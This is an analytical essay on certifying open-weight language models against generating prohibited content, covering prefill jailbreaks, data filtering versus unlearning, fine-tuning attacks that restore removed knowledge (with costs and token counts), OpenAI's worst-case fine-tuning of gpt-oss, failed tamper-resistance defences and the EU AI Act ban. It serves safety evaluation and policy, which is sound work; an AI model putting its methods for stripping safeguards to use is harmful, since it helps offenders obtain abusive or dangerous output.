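Some hosted services have deliberately offered prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that developers use it to skip introductory remarks, set the format of an answer and keep a character consistent in role play. The company has since restricted it. Anthropic's developer reference page *Create a Message* says that some models accept a partly written answer and others return an error. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) says that Claude 4.6 and all later models return an error.

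Anthropic also tests for susceptibility to prefilling in its safety evaluations. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 has a section on jailbreaks and prefilling. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 had improved on most other measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6. A certifier could ask for the same measurement on an open-weight model, where the weakness matters more because nobody can switch prefilling off.

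The tester would give the model each request several times, first with no opening and then with openings of increasing length, and publish a failure rate for each length. A single average would hide the kind of decline that Zhang and colleagues found. The tester should also vary the wording and keep some openings private, as with benchmark questions.

Short openings deserve the most weight. They can signal agreement without containing anything prohibited, so any harmful detail in the answer comes from the model, and the tester doesn't have to write the beginning of an illegal text. Long openings test whether the model can still stop partway through a harmful answer, but the grader has to ignore any harmful detail the opening already contained.

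To check for a banned text that already exists, a certifier could reuse the extraction test for memorised books. The certifier would put a request in the user's turn and the opening of the text at the start of the model's turn, where refusal training has its effect.

If a model produces prohibited content only when the tester supplies the start of its answer, its refusals were hiding an ability that anyone running the model locally can use. If it passes with openings of every length, it may have learned to recover from bad openings, or it may lack the knowledge to continue them. The test cannot distinguish these two cases, which matters for an open-weight model because fine-tuning on a few hundred compliant answers can remove a habit of refusing but would not teach the model a subject it had never learned.

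## Filtering text before training: how much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Several teams have measured how much fine-tuning it takes to teach a model a subject that was filtered out of its training data. They worked with biology and medicine, which have plenty of lawful text and ready-made exams. Their findings are the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard can withstand fine-tuning. The results probably apply to some terrorist manuals, but much less to propaganda or abusive stories.

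### Taking biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web pages and scientific papers, and others on the same material after filtering out documents on certain topics in virology and laboratory technique. These topics stand in for knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. The team wanted the filtered models to retain other knowledge of biology.

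To build the filter, the team used another language model to search 15,231 research papers on the unwanted topics for technical terms that seldom appear elsewhere. The resulting list had 6,178 terms. Software searched every training document for them, and about 92% of the documents passed immediately. The strict version of the filter deleted every document that contained two or more of the terms. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Even with the classifier checking every stage, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

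The word list caught 98% of the unwanted papers in a test, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. Losing that harmless text did little measurable damage to the model, as the average score on four general tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model and 55.5% for the strictly filtered one.

Measuring what the models knew about the unwanted topics was harder. The team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the scores were 36% and 24%, so the filtered model did no better than chance.

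The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about the unwanted topics. They went through the collection twice, which took 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). For comparison, they also fine-tuned models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes unwanted text. They tested a second version of circuit breaking that disturbs the activations during this training, to provoke the unwanted behaviour and train against it. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these methods. The models had no chat training, so the experiment did not include ordinary refusal training, which is even easier to remove.

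The models that withstood fine-tuning still learned something from it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, read the same result as showing that fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens restores the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues say that a different attack would probably recover more knowledge from their models. Their unfiltered model was also weak. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, did better, scoring 65% on the 868 questions, so a commercial developer would have more knowledge to keep out.

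### Why unlearning comes undone sooner

In the most telling comparison, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers. The models protected by circuit breaking quickly regained their scores on the biology exam, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models evidently learned nothing about the unwanted topics from the articles, so the circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge.

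An unlearning method starts with a network that already contains the facts, spread over billions of weights in ways nobody can trace. RMU, a widely used method, trains the network to push its activations in a random direction on unwanted text and leave them unchanged on other text. The model then performs badly on the subject, but much of what it learned in pretraining is still there, so fine-tuning only has to cancel the push. A model trained without text on the subject has to learn it from the attacker's examples, which takes longer.

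The pace of recovery fits this explanation. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) fine-tuned unlearned and filtered models on medical papers. The unlearned model started out worse at predicting medical text but improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

An honest developer could therefore wrongly conclude that an unlearned model is free of prohibited knowledge. The model might fail a test of that knowledge at release, but a customer could then unintentionally restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on company documents.

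### Finer filters and active suppression

Deleting whole documents is an imprecise way to remove a subject. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in those pages. Heron learned its banned manual from quotations in much the same way. A filter that deleted every document containing such a quotation would also delete a lot of harmless text.

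They instead removed individual tokens. Using medicine as the unwanted subject, they trained a classifier to label each token from its context, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. They then either replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker or let the model read them without learning to predict them.

Replacing individual medical tokens in the training text worked best. A 1.8-billion-parameter model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For filtering whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

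The factor of 7,000 describes the model's lack of knowledge at the end of training. Its resistance to fine-tuning was much smaller. To bring it up to the ordinary model's level on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens as for a model unlearned with RMU. With document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as with RMU.

This seems to conflict with the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. They used a different unlearning method and larger models, but the measure of success probably matters too. They counted correct exam answers, whereas Rathi and Radford measured how well the model predicted medical prose. A model can get better at predicting prose by learning its vocabulary and phrasing, well before it learns many facts.

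In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to go beyond filtering. They removed the documents most related to medicine from the training data, which made up 20% of its tokens, and trained normally on the rest. But after every 50 steps, they took one step that made the text of some of the removed documents less probable.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens this took. They applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data.

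| Safeguard | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size. At the largest size, restoring the knowledge took 20.36 times as much fine-tuning as it did without suppression. Suppression also caused a small loss in general ability and a larger one in biology, the neighbouring subject.

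Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that, in absolute terms, it still takes very little fine-tuning to bring the knowledge back. A hundred thousand tokens is about as much text as one novel, and two million is about twenty novels. A modern processor could get through even the larger amount in under a minute. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model had lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions, as opposed to medical prose. The team trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

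How little a model seems to know at release is a poor guide to how long it will stay that way. In the experiments at 521 million weights, the model treated with RMU did worse on medical questions than the suppressed model, yet the attacker needed only a tenth as many tokens to restore its knowledge. A variant of suppression that used a cruder training procedure made models seem far more ignorant, but nearly all of that extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. A certifier has to fine-tune a copy of the model to find out how long the ignorance lasts, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

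### What the fine-tuning costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens, that comes to

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The processors that O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining averaged 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, one processor would finish the fine-tuning attack in about six hours. Maiwald and colleagues estimate from the reported duration of the attacks that it would take nearly ten hours on a slightly newer processor, at a cost of about $50.

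Filtering is the most durable safeguard anyone has demonstrated in a language model of this size, yet attacking it costs about as much as a restaurant meal for two. Pretraining the model took 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack, and about 15,600 processor-hours. Creţu and colleagues wanted modifying an open-weight image generator to take about as much effort as training a new one. Filtering falls short of that standard by a factor of more than a thousand.

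O'Brien and colleagues think attackers are more likely to be held back by a lack of suitable text than by computing, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They suggest that a good collection of fine-tuning text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. For comparison, the WMDP datasets and exams, which also cover fields other than biology, cost more than $200,000 to create.

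That estimate is rough. The 24,453 papers came from a public database, so much of the money presumably went to people who knew which papers to choose. But the papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous instructions, which would be harder to find and check. O'Brien and colleagues leave to future work how much less effective an attack is when the text is poor, which matters more to the value of their safeguard than another factor of ten in computing would. If carelessly selected text works nearly as well, the need for expert selection is not much of a barrier.

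Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on the amino acid sequences of proteins, leaving out the proteins of viruses. Such models learn from these sequences much as a language model learns from words. Leaving out the viral proteins made the larger models clearly worse at several tasks involving them and hardly affected performance on other tasks. The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins, using data that was free to obtain. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance took at most 20 hours on one processor and cost less than $80.

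Public databases contain most of these sequences, so an attacker could easily get them. Without them, the models were not very good at inferring the missing virus families from the others. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging, because restricting access to the data could add real protection. Their argument is specific to biology, though, since nobody can restrict access to the English language.

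It is also unclear whether larger models need more or less fine-tuning to recover the filtered knowledge. Larger protein models needed more, even as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed proportionally less. In the DETER experiments, the number of tokens needed after document filtering fell slightly with model size, while the number needed after suppression rose fivefold. All of these models are much smaller than the best open-weight models of 2026, so extrapolating in either direction would be unwise.

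A certificate could still use such measurements to support the resistance claim, but it would have to state the absolute amount of fine-tuning, the kind of text used and the level of performance that counted as recovery. Without the absolute amount, "twenty times more resistant" could mean that recovery takes twenty novels' worth of text instead of one.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A user may be able to get around filtering without fine-tuning the model, by putting the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the summary, so combining it with filtering let each method make up for a weakness in the other. But every defence failed when the team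 both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summary.

They add that someone who can search for a text can also read it, so the model may contribute little. This is reasonable for looking up a fact, but a user who can't follow a technical paper would want the model to explain it. The experiment provides less evidence about that use, because the team asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary at hand. A model that misidentifies bone cysts as bacteria might copy an answer out of a medical paper but be unable to explain the paper usefully.

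The distinction is important for terrorist manuals. Many are short enough to fit in a prompt, and the model could then help adapt the instructions or fix a step that went wrong. That requires background knowledge, some of which a filter might have removed. Nobody seems to have measured how much a filtered model helps in this situation.

A local model with a search tool could also fetch the text itself, and the developer can't control which tools other people connect to it.

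### Rare facts and common language

Other teams had found that removing harmful text could make a model's later safety training less effective, and O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering worked so much better for biology. They suspect that filtering works better when the behaviour requires precise knowledge. A particular fact about a virus appears in a small share of documents, and a model trained on none of them usually won't know it. They call toxic language or a willingness to help with a crime a propensity, which a model can show without any unusual knowledge. Several experiments support this hypothesis.

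In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights. Their categories of harm included sexual content, harassment, fraud and violence. After refusal training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. They were then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals by accident. After this fine-tuning, the model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on text that scored 0.

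Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another possibility is that the safest text was less varied and produced a weaker model, and a difference of five points is not large. Still, the filter did not provide the kind of protection seen in biology. The team got better results by adding text than by removing it. When they added harmful passages rewritten with explanations, examples of refusals and lessons about why the material was harmful, compliance after the mathematics training fell to 20.0%.

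That damage was accidental, but an attacker would fine-tune on harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, using 3,900 examples. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, but considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of compliance. Both models were small, and the team cautions that larger ones may behave differently.

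Hateful language gives a similar picture. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion weights on a cleaned collection of web text, adding varying amounts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. On prompts about minority groups and disabled people, the model with 10% of its data from 4chan scored 49.5, and the model trained only on the cleaned text scored 41.4. Taking out every 4chan post therefore removed only about a sixth of the toxicity. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, it removed about a third. (The cleaned collection was not perfectly clean, so some of the rest may have come from abuse that the cleaning missed.)

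Li and colleagues then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activations as they generated text. With the strongest steering, the toxicity score fell to 2.6 for the model trained on 4chan, but only to 19.8 for the one trained without it. The model trained on 4chan had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made the steering more effective. This is an argument against filtering for companies that host their own models. But someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the steering, and if they want toxic text, the model trained on 4chan will serve them better.

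So filtering does have some effect on propensities. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already found this in an earlier generation of models, where removing toxic text made the models less able both to produce such text and to recognise it. But a modest reduction before any attack is a much weaker result than one that survives 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford suggest a reason for the difference. When they trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, the models with medical tokens removed learned this better than the unfiltered model did, refusing twice as often. A medical question is full of words these models were never trained on, so they only have to learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. Toxic writing, however, consists of familiar words that appear in other contexts during pretraining, and removing them all would leave the model unable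 to write.

### Abusive stories, propaganda and manuals

None of these teams removed sexual writing about children or terrorist material from a model's training data and then tried to restore the model's ability to produce it. Maini and colleagues came closest because their filter covered sexual content, but they report a single success rate for all kinds of harmful requests. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from studies of other kinds of content.

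Filtering offers relatively little protection against abusive stories, because a model that can write fiction already has nearly all the abilities needed to write them. A filter could make the model less fluent in the genre, as it made image generators worse at drawing children. But the scarcity of specialist text, which may be the main obstacle in biology, would hardly hinder an attacker here. Restoring the ability would probably take far fewer than 300 million tokens.

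The filter would also work less well. O'Brien and colleagues could begin with a word list because virology papers contain terms that appear almost nowhere else, but an abusive story may contain no unusual words. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes the usual alternatives, blocking known websites or training a classifier. Blocking pornographic sites reduces pornography in the data, but it leaves other harmful text and also removes text by or about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. A developer might accept losing that text if the filter made the model safe, but these results give little reason to expect that it would.

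Filtering is only slightly more promising for propaganda. A recruitment essay relies on grievance, flattery and threats, which a model can learn from novels and political speeches. To imitate a particular group convincingly, the model also needs the group's names, slogans and doctrines. A filter could in principle remove these facts, but they appear throughout news reports and histories, so the model would also lose much of its knowledge of recent wars. It might also become worse at recognising propaganda, which would make it less useful to moderators and analysts. And a user could restore the missing names and slogans by adding a paragraph to the prompt.

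Filtering out technical manuals would most closely resemble the biology experiments, but how well it worked would depend on how rare the technical details are. The biology filter targeted research that few web pages discuss, while some knowledge about explosives appears in ordinary chemistry textbooks. Other attacks need no technical knowledge. When the stripped copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 points of advice on a vehicle attack, it was probably drawing on common sense and old news stories, which no practical filter would have removed.

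A certificate that covered all terrorist material under one heading would therefore combine a claim that filtering can support with several that it can't. A more accurate certificate would name the technical subjects removed from the training data, report how much knowledge of them fine-tuning restored, and make no claim about propaganda based on filtering alone.

Researchers could test the inference about stories without using any illegal text. They could choose a harmless kind of story that combines common elements in a rare way, such as courtroom dramas about lighthouse keepers, and remove every example from the training data. They could then compare how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the model's ability to write these stories with how much it takes to restore its knowledge of a filtered technical subject. If the model wrote a decent lighthouse drama on the first request, before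 any fine-tuning, the filtering would not have removed that ability.

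## Testing the model after fine-tuning it for harm: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Since fine-tuning can undo a safeguard, a tester can fine-tune a copy of the model and then measure what the copy can do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight language model, in August 2025. Developers of other open-weight models had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that those figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

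*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) had already shown how misleading such figures can be. Working with FAR.AI, the researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model from DeepSeek and three hosted models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that customers can fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, the models refused nearly every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. Murphy and colleagues want developers of open-weight or fine-tunable models to evaluate each model's "evil twin", a copy with the same abilities and no refusals.

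A certificate based on this kind of test would cover both the released model and the most harmful fine-tuned copy the tester could make. Such a test is the most direct evidence anyone could offer for the resistance claim, which is that no one has the resources to make the model produce prohibited content.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The OpenAI team worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They trained one copy to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they thought gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

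OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far more capable than the stranger who fine-tuned Heron on a few hundred examples.

The team compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI's safety policy calls a model's capability "High" in biology if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already decided that o3 fell below that level, so a copy of gpt-oss that did worse than o3 would presumably fall below that level too. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse. They also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba and, in biology, with human experts.

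### What the worst copies could do

Fine-tuning reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero and left the model's other abilities largely intact. In one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the copy trained for biology scored higher than the human experts.

That copy still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and beat it by one point on the remaining test. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3. Experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The copy was generally more capable than the other open-weight models, but on most of OpenAI's tests at least one of those models already came close to gpt-oss as released.

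Training for hacking achieved very little. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so the training had no refusals to remove, and many of the model's failures came from managing time poorly and using tools clumsily. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly expand what people could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

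Fine-tuning removed the model's refusals, so its safeguards did not hold. The result was still reassuring because the model was not good enough at biology or hacking to cross OpenAI's threshold. A test of this kind can therefore clear a weak model with useless safeguards. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm, but the certificate should state whether the model passed because its safeguards held or because it was too weak to cross the threshold.

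The team also ran the tests on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. They say its abilities were similar to the final version's. But to issue a certificate tied to a cryptographic hash, the tester would have to repeat at least part of the work on the released file.

### The outside review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was one of several outside reviewers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days and did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

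METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six recommendations that METR considered urgent. The exception concerned the threshold for counting a model as High, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them.

An outsider can therefore see that the fine-tuned copy mostly scored below o3, but not how far o3 itself was below the threshold. A company may reasonably use its own judgement in deciding whether to release a product, but a certificate needs a published threshold so that others can check the verdict.

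### Why a pass proves less than a failure

Let *H*(*W*) measure the harm that someone could do with a model whose weights are *W*, and let *A* be the set of all changes an attacker could afford to make. If *h* is the most harm a certifier will accept, the resistance claim is

*H*(*a*(*W*)) ≤ *h* for every change *a* in *A*

A tester can try only some of these changes, so the worst copy they find may not be the worst possible. One copy above *h* disproves the claim, but no number of copies below *h* can prove it.

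The rule used for Heron's 10,000 refusals doesn't help here, because nobody can draw a fair sample of attack methods, some of which don't exist yet.

OpenAI reduced this problem by attacking its own model with training methods that few offenders could match. Wallace and colleagues note that their attack may still have fallen short because their specialist dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. An attacker also has years to improve on their attempt, because the weights remain available.

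One skilled group can also make a dangerous copy and give it to everyone else, so offenders don't each have to pay for the attack. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions excluded a case like this, in which a biology company with greater resources retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. The company might have no harmful purpose. A certifier should therefore assume the budget of the best-equipped group likely to share its work, even if the typical offender has only a home computer.

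*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can also attack it by manipulating its prompts or internal activations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged. A complete test would combine these methods with fine-tuning.

### Safeguards that failed when someone else tested them

Some developers hope to make the weights themselves resist fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents one such method, TAR, and describes it as the first to withstand rigorous testing. Its designers trained the model to lose knowledge about weapons, then tried to restore that knowledge with 28 fine-tuning attacks.

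In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of these attacks five times each with the designers' software, changing only the random choices made during training. With the safeguard in place, the model scored about 25%, no better than guessing, on WMDP-Bio, the biology exam that O'Brien and colleagues later used. In the original tests, two of the three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack raised it above 60%, close to the model's score before it received the safeguard.

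Chance alone can therefore make a weak safeguard look strong. Suppose an attack works in one run out of five. A developer who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker who runs it ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues also found that an earlier version of the protected model scored 25% on the exam in its standard format, but more than 45% when they put the same questions in a chat format. Much of the knowledge was evidently still there. The designers' next version no longer had this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

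Qi and colleagues also object to averaging the results of the 28 attacks. Most were variations on one approach, and the two that used adapters broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks left the exam score at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%, which would make the safeguard look successful even though an attacker would use an adapter and reach 60%.

According to Casper and colleagues, designers of safeguards against harmful fine-tuning often report that their safeguards withstand training on thousands of examples or more, but when other teams test them, the best hold for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood many more steps, but the same team designed both the safeguard and the attack.

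A later paper, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), tested models more systematically. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight language models and searched automatically for the most damaging version of each. Answers to harmful requests received scores from 0 to 1 based on how fully and convincingly the model complied. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74 without reducing the model's result on a general exam by more than a tenth.

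Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model with published defences against tampering. Only one defence, TAR, lowered the worst score much, from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the general exam before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version, so some of the apparent protection may be lost ability.

The condition about the general exam is important for anyone trying to make the worst copy. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness without it, one model's exam accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. Murphy and colleagues similarly made a copy of the DeepSeek model that scored over 93% for harmfulness but had stopped reasoning and gave much poorer answers. A tester who looked only at refusals could mistake a copy that agrees to everything but knows very little for the worst one possible, and miss a more capable copy.

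Most of these experiments used models with at most eight billion weights. In smaller trials, Hossain and colleagues found that models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to fine-tune for harm.

Qi and colleagues suggest borrowing from the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A model's certificate could similarly state the methods, budget and data that the testers used, the number of repeated runs, and the date. The comparison understates the risk from models, because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while someone who breaks one copy of a model can share it with anyone.

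### Whether one more model adds harm

Wallace and colleagues gave considerable weight to comparing gpt-oss with models that people could already download. If an attacker can get the same help from an existing model, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. This argument is strongest when the existing models are open-weight, because nobody can withdraw them. A developer can also compare two models on the same test more easily than predict how many attacks either would cause.

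The main objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule lets each new model score up to two points above the best one available. After ten releases, the best model could score 20 points higher without any developer breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say that developers should consider the absolute risk as well.

A new model may also increase harm without scoring higher on any test, for example if it runs on cheaper computers or makes fewer mistakes. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use and error rates could matter and that they did not measure either.

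The comparison was also unbalanced because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the other open-weight models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, and so overstated how much harm its release would add. The imbalance does not affect the assessment of how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms.

The comparison is useful to a government deciding whether to restrict a release, but it is a poor basis for a certificate about prohibited content. The law does not excuse an abusive story because another model could have written it, and a legislator who reads that a model is "certified" will not take this to mean it is no worse than uncertified models. A certificate should report what the worst copy could do and leave the comparison to whoever decides what to allow.

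### Whether other developers have done the same

Casper and colleagues examined the most downloaded language model of 2025, as of October, from each of ten organisations. Only OpenAI reported testing a modified copy, though the others may have run such tests without publishing them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no sign in public documents that leading developers were thoroughly evaluating their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

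A brief search in December 2026 found no comparable test for three of the year's large open-weight models: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4. The search could easily have missed tests in the developers' technical documents.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability with an open-weight release. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, but still did better than its predecessor. These figures show the effect of filtering before anyone attacks the model. Moonshot would have to fine-tune a copy on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did, to find out how much of the 9.5-point difference an attacker could recover.

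Amazon's licence for Ergo allows users to fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model if they follow its acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Since Amazon expects modified copies to circulate, a test of the released file alone would miss much of how people will use Ergo.

### A worst copy for abusive or terrorist writing

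OpenAI's finding about refusals applies directly to text, because gpt-oss is a language model. The reassuring part is harder to apply. Gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's threshold because it lacked certain skills, but a model that can write good fiction already has the skills to write an abusive story.

Once a tester had used lawful examples to remove such a model's refusals, the altered copy would almost certainly write what the tester requested, so any capable model would fail. A certifier would learn little from that result, but the amount of data, computing and skill the tester needed could show whether one model's safeguards are much harder to remove than another's.

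The copy's technical ability matters for terrorist manuals, so a tester could learn more by following OpenAI's approach. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless in themselves but measured skills an attacker would need, such as spotting errors in a laboratory procedure. A tester could measure comparable skills in ordinary chemistry or engineering before and after fine-tuning. The results would be indirect evidence, and Qi and colleagues' experience with the biology exam suggests using several tests in different formats.

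Propaganda would need a different measure. Testers could invent a harmless political movement, have the copy write recruitment material for it, and compare the material's effect on volunteers with that of human-written material.

The pass mark would also have to differ between the subjects. For manuals, a certifier could do as Tech Against Terrorism's graders did and consider how much the copy helps beyond an ordinary web search. That standard makes little sense for abusive stories, because the story itself is prohibited, however easily someone could find a similar one elsewhere.

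A tester who wanted the most harmful copy of the model would train it on real abusive stories or terrorist manuals. This training could itself be a crime, but a tester who skips it might underestimate what an offender could make. The underestimate is probably small for stories but could be large for technical manuals.

An authorised body that made such a copy would have to keep it offline and delete it afterwards. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned weights and described its methods only in general terms. A certifier could do the same and publish the cost of the attack in broad bands, although even this would help offenders choose the easiest model to modify.

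## The EU ban and its line at "significant technical modification"

Almost any capable open-weight model will fail if testers may change it without limit, so a standard has to specify which changes count against the developer. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A developer's responsibility under the ban depends partly on whether someone must make a "significant technical modification" before the system can generate such material.

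The ban comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. It applies to "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system that generates or manipulates such material. A companion ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented. That ban is aimed mainly at "nudification" apps, which alter photographs to make people appear undressed. Companies had until 2 December to make existing systems comply.

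### When a provider breaks the ban

Read alone, those words would outlaw nearly every capable image generator. A further paragraph narrows the ban for providers, the Act's term for those who develop a system and supply it. They break the ban if prohibited material is what the system is for. They also break it if the system has some other purpose but both of these conditions hold:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
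- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

A company can therefore lawfully sell a model that can produce CSAM, as long as its safeguards are good enough. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide by the law firm William Fry, advises providers to keep a written assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, with evidence of their safeguards and tests.

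The new provisions do not define "reproducible". A court would presumably call an image reproducible if it takes 9 to 12 tries to generate, as with Creţu and colleagues' filtered generators, but probably not if it appears once in 21 million tries. Regulators will have to choose a threshold between those figures or decide case by case.

### Pictures but not stories

The ban takes its definition of CSAM from a 2011 EU directive. That definition mostly covers material that "visually depicts" a child, along with live performances, so a written story almost certainly falls outside it. The companion ban lists "images, videos, audio or similar material", and the regulation explains realism in terms of a person's face, voice or body, so text is very unlikely to count there either. Neither ban mentions terrorist material.

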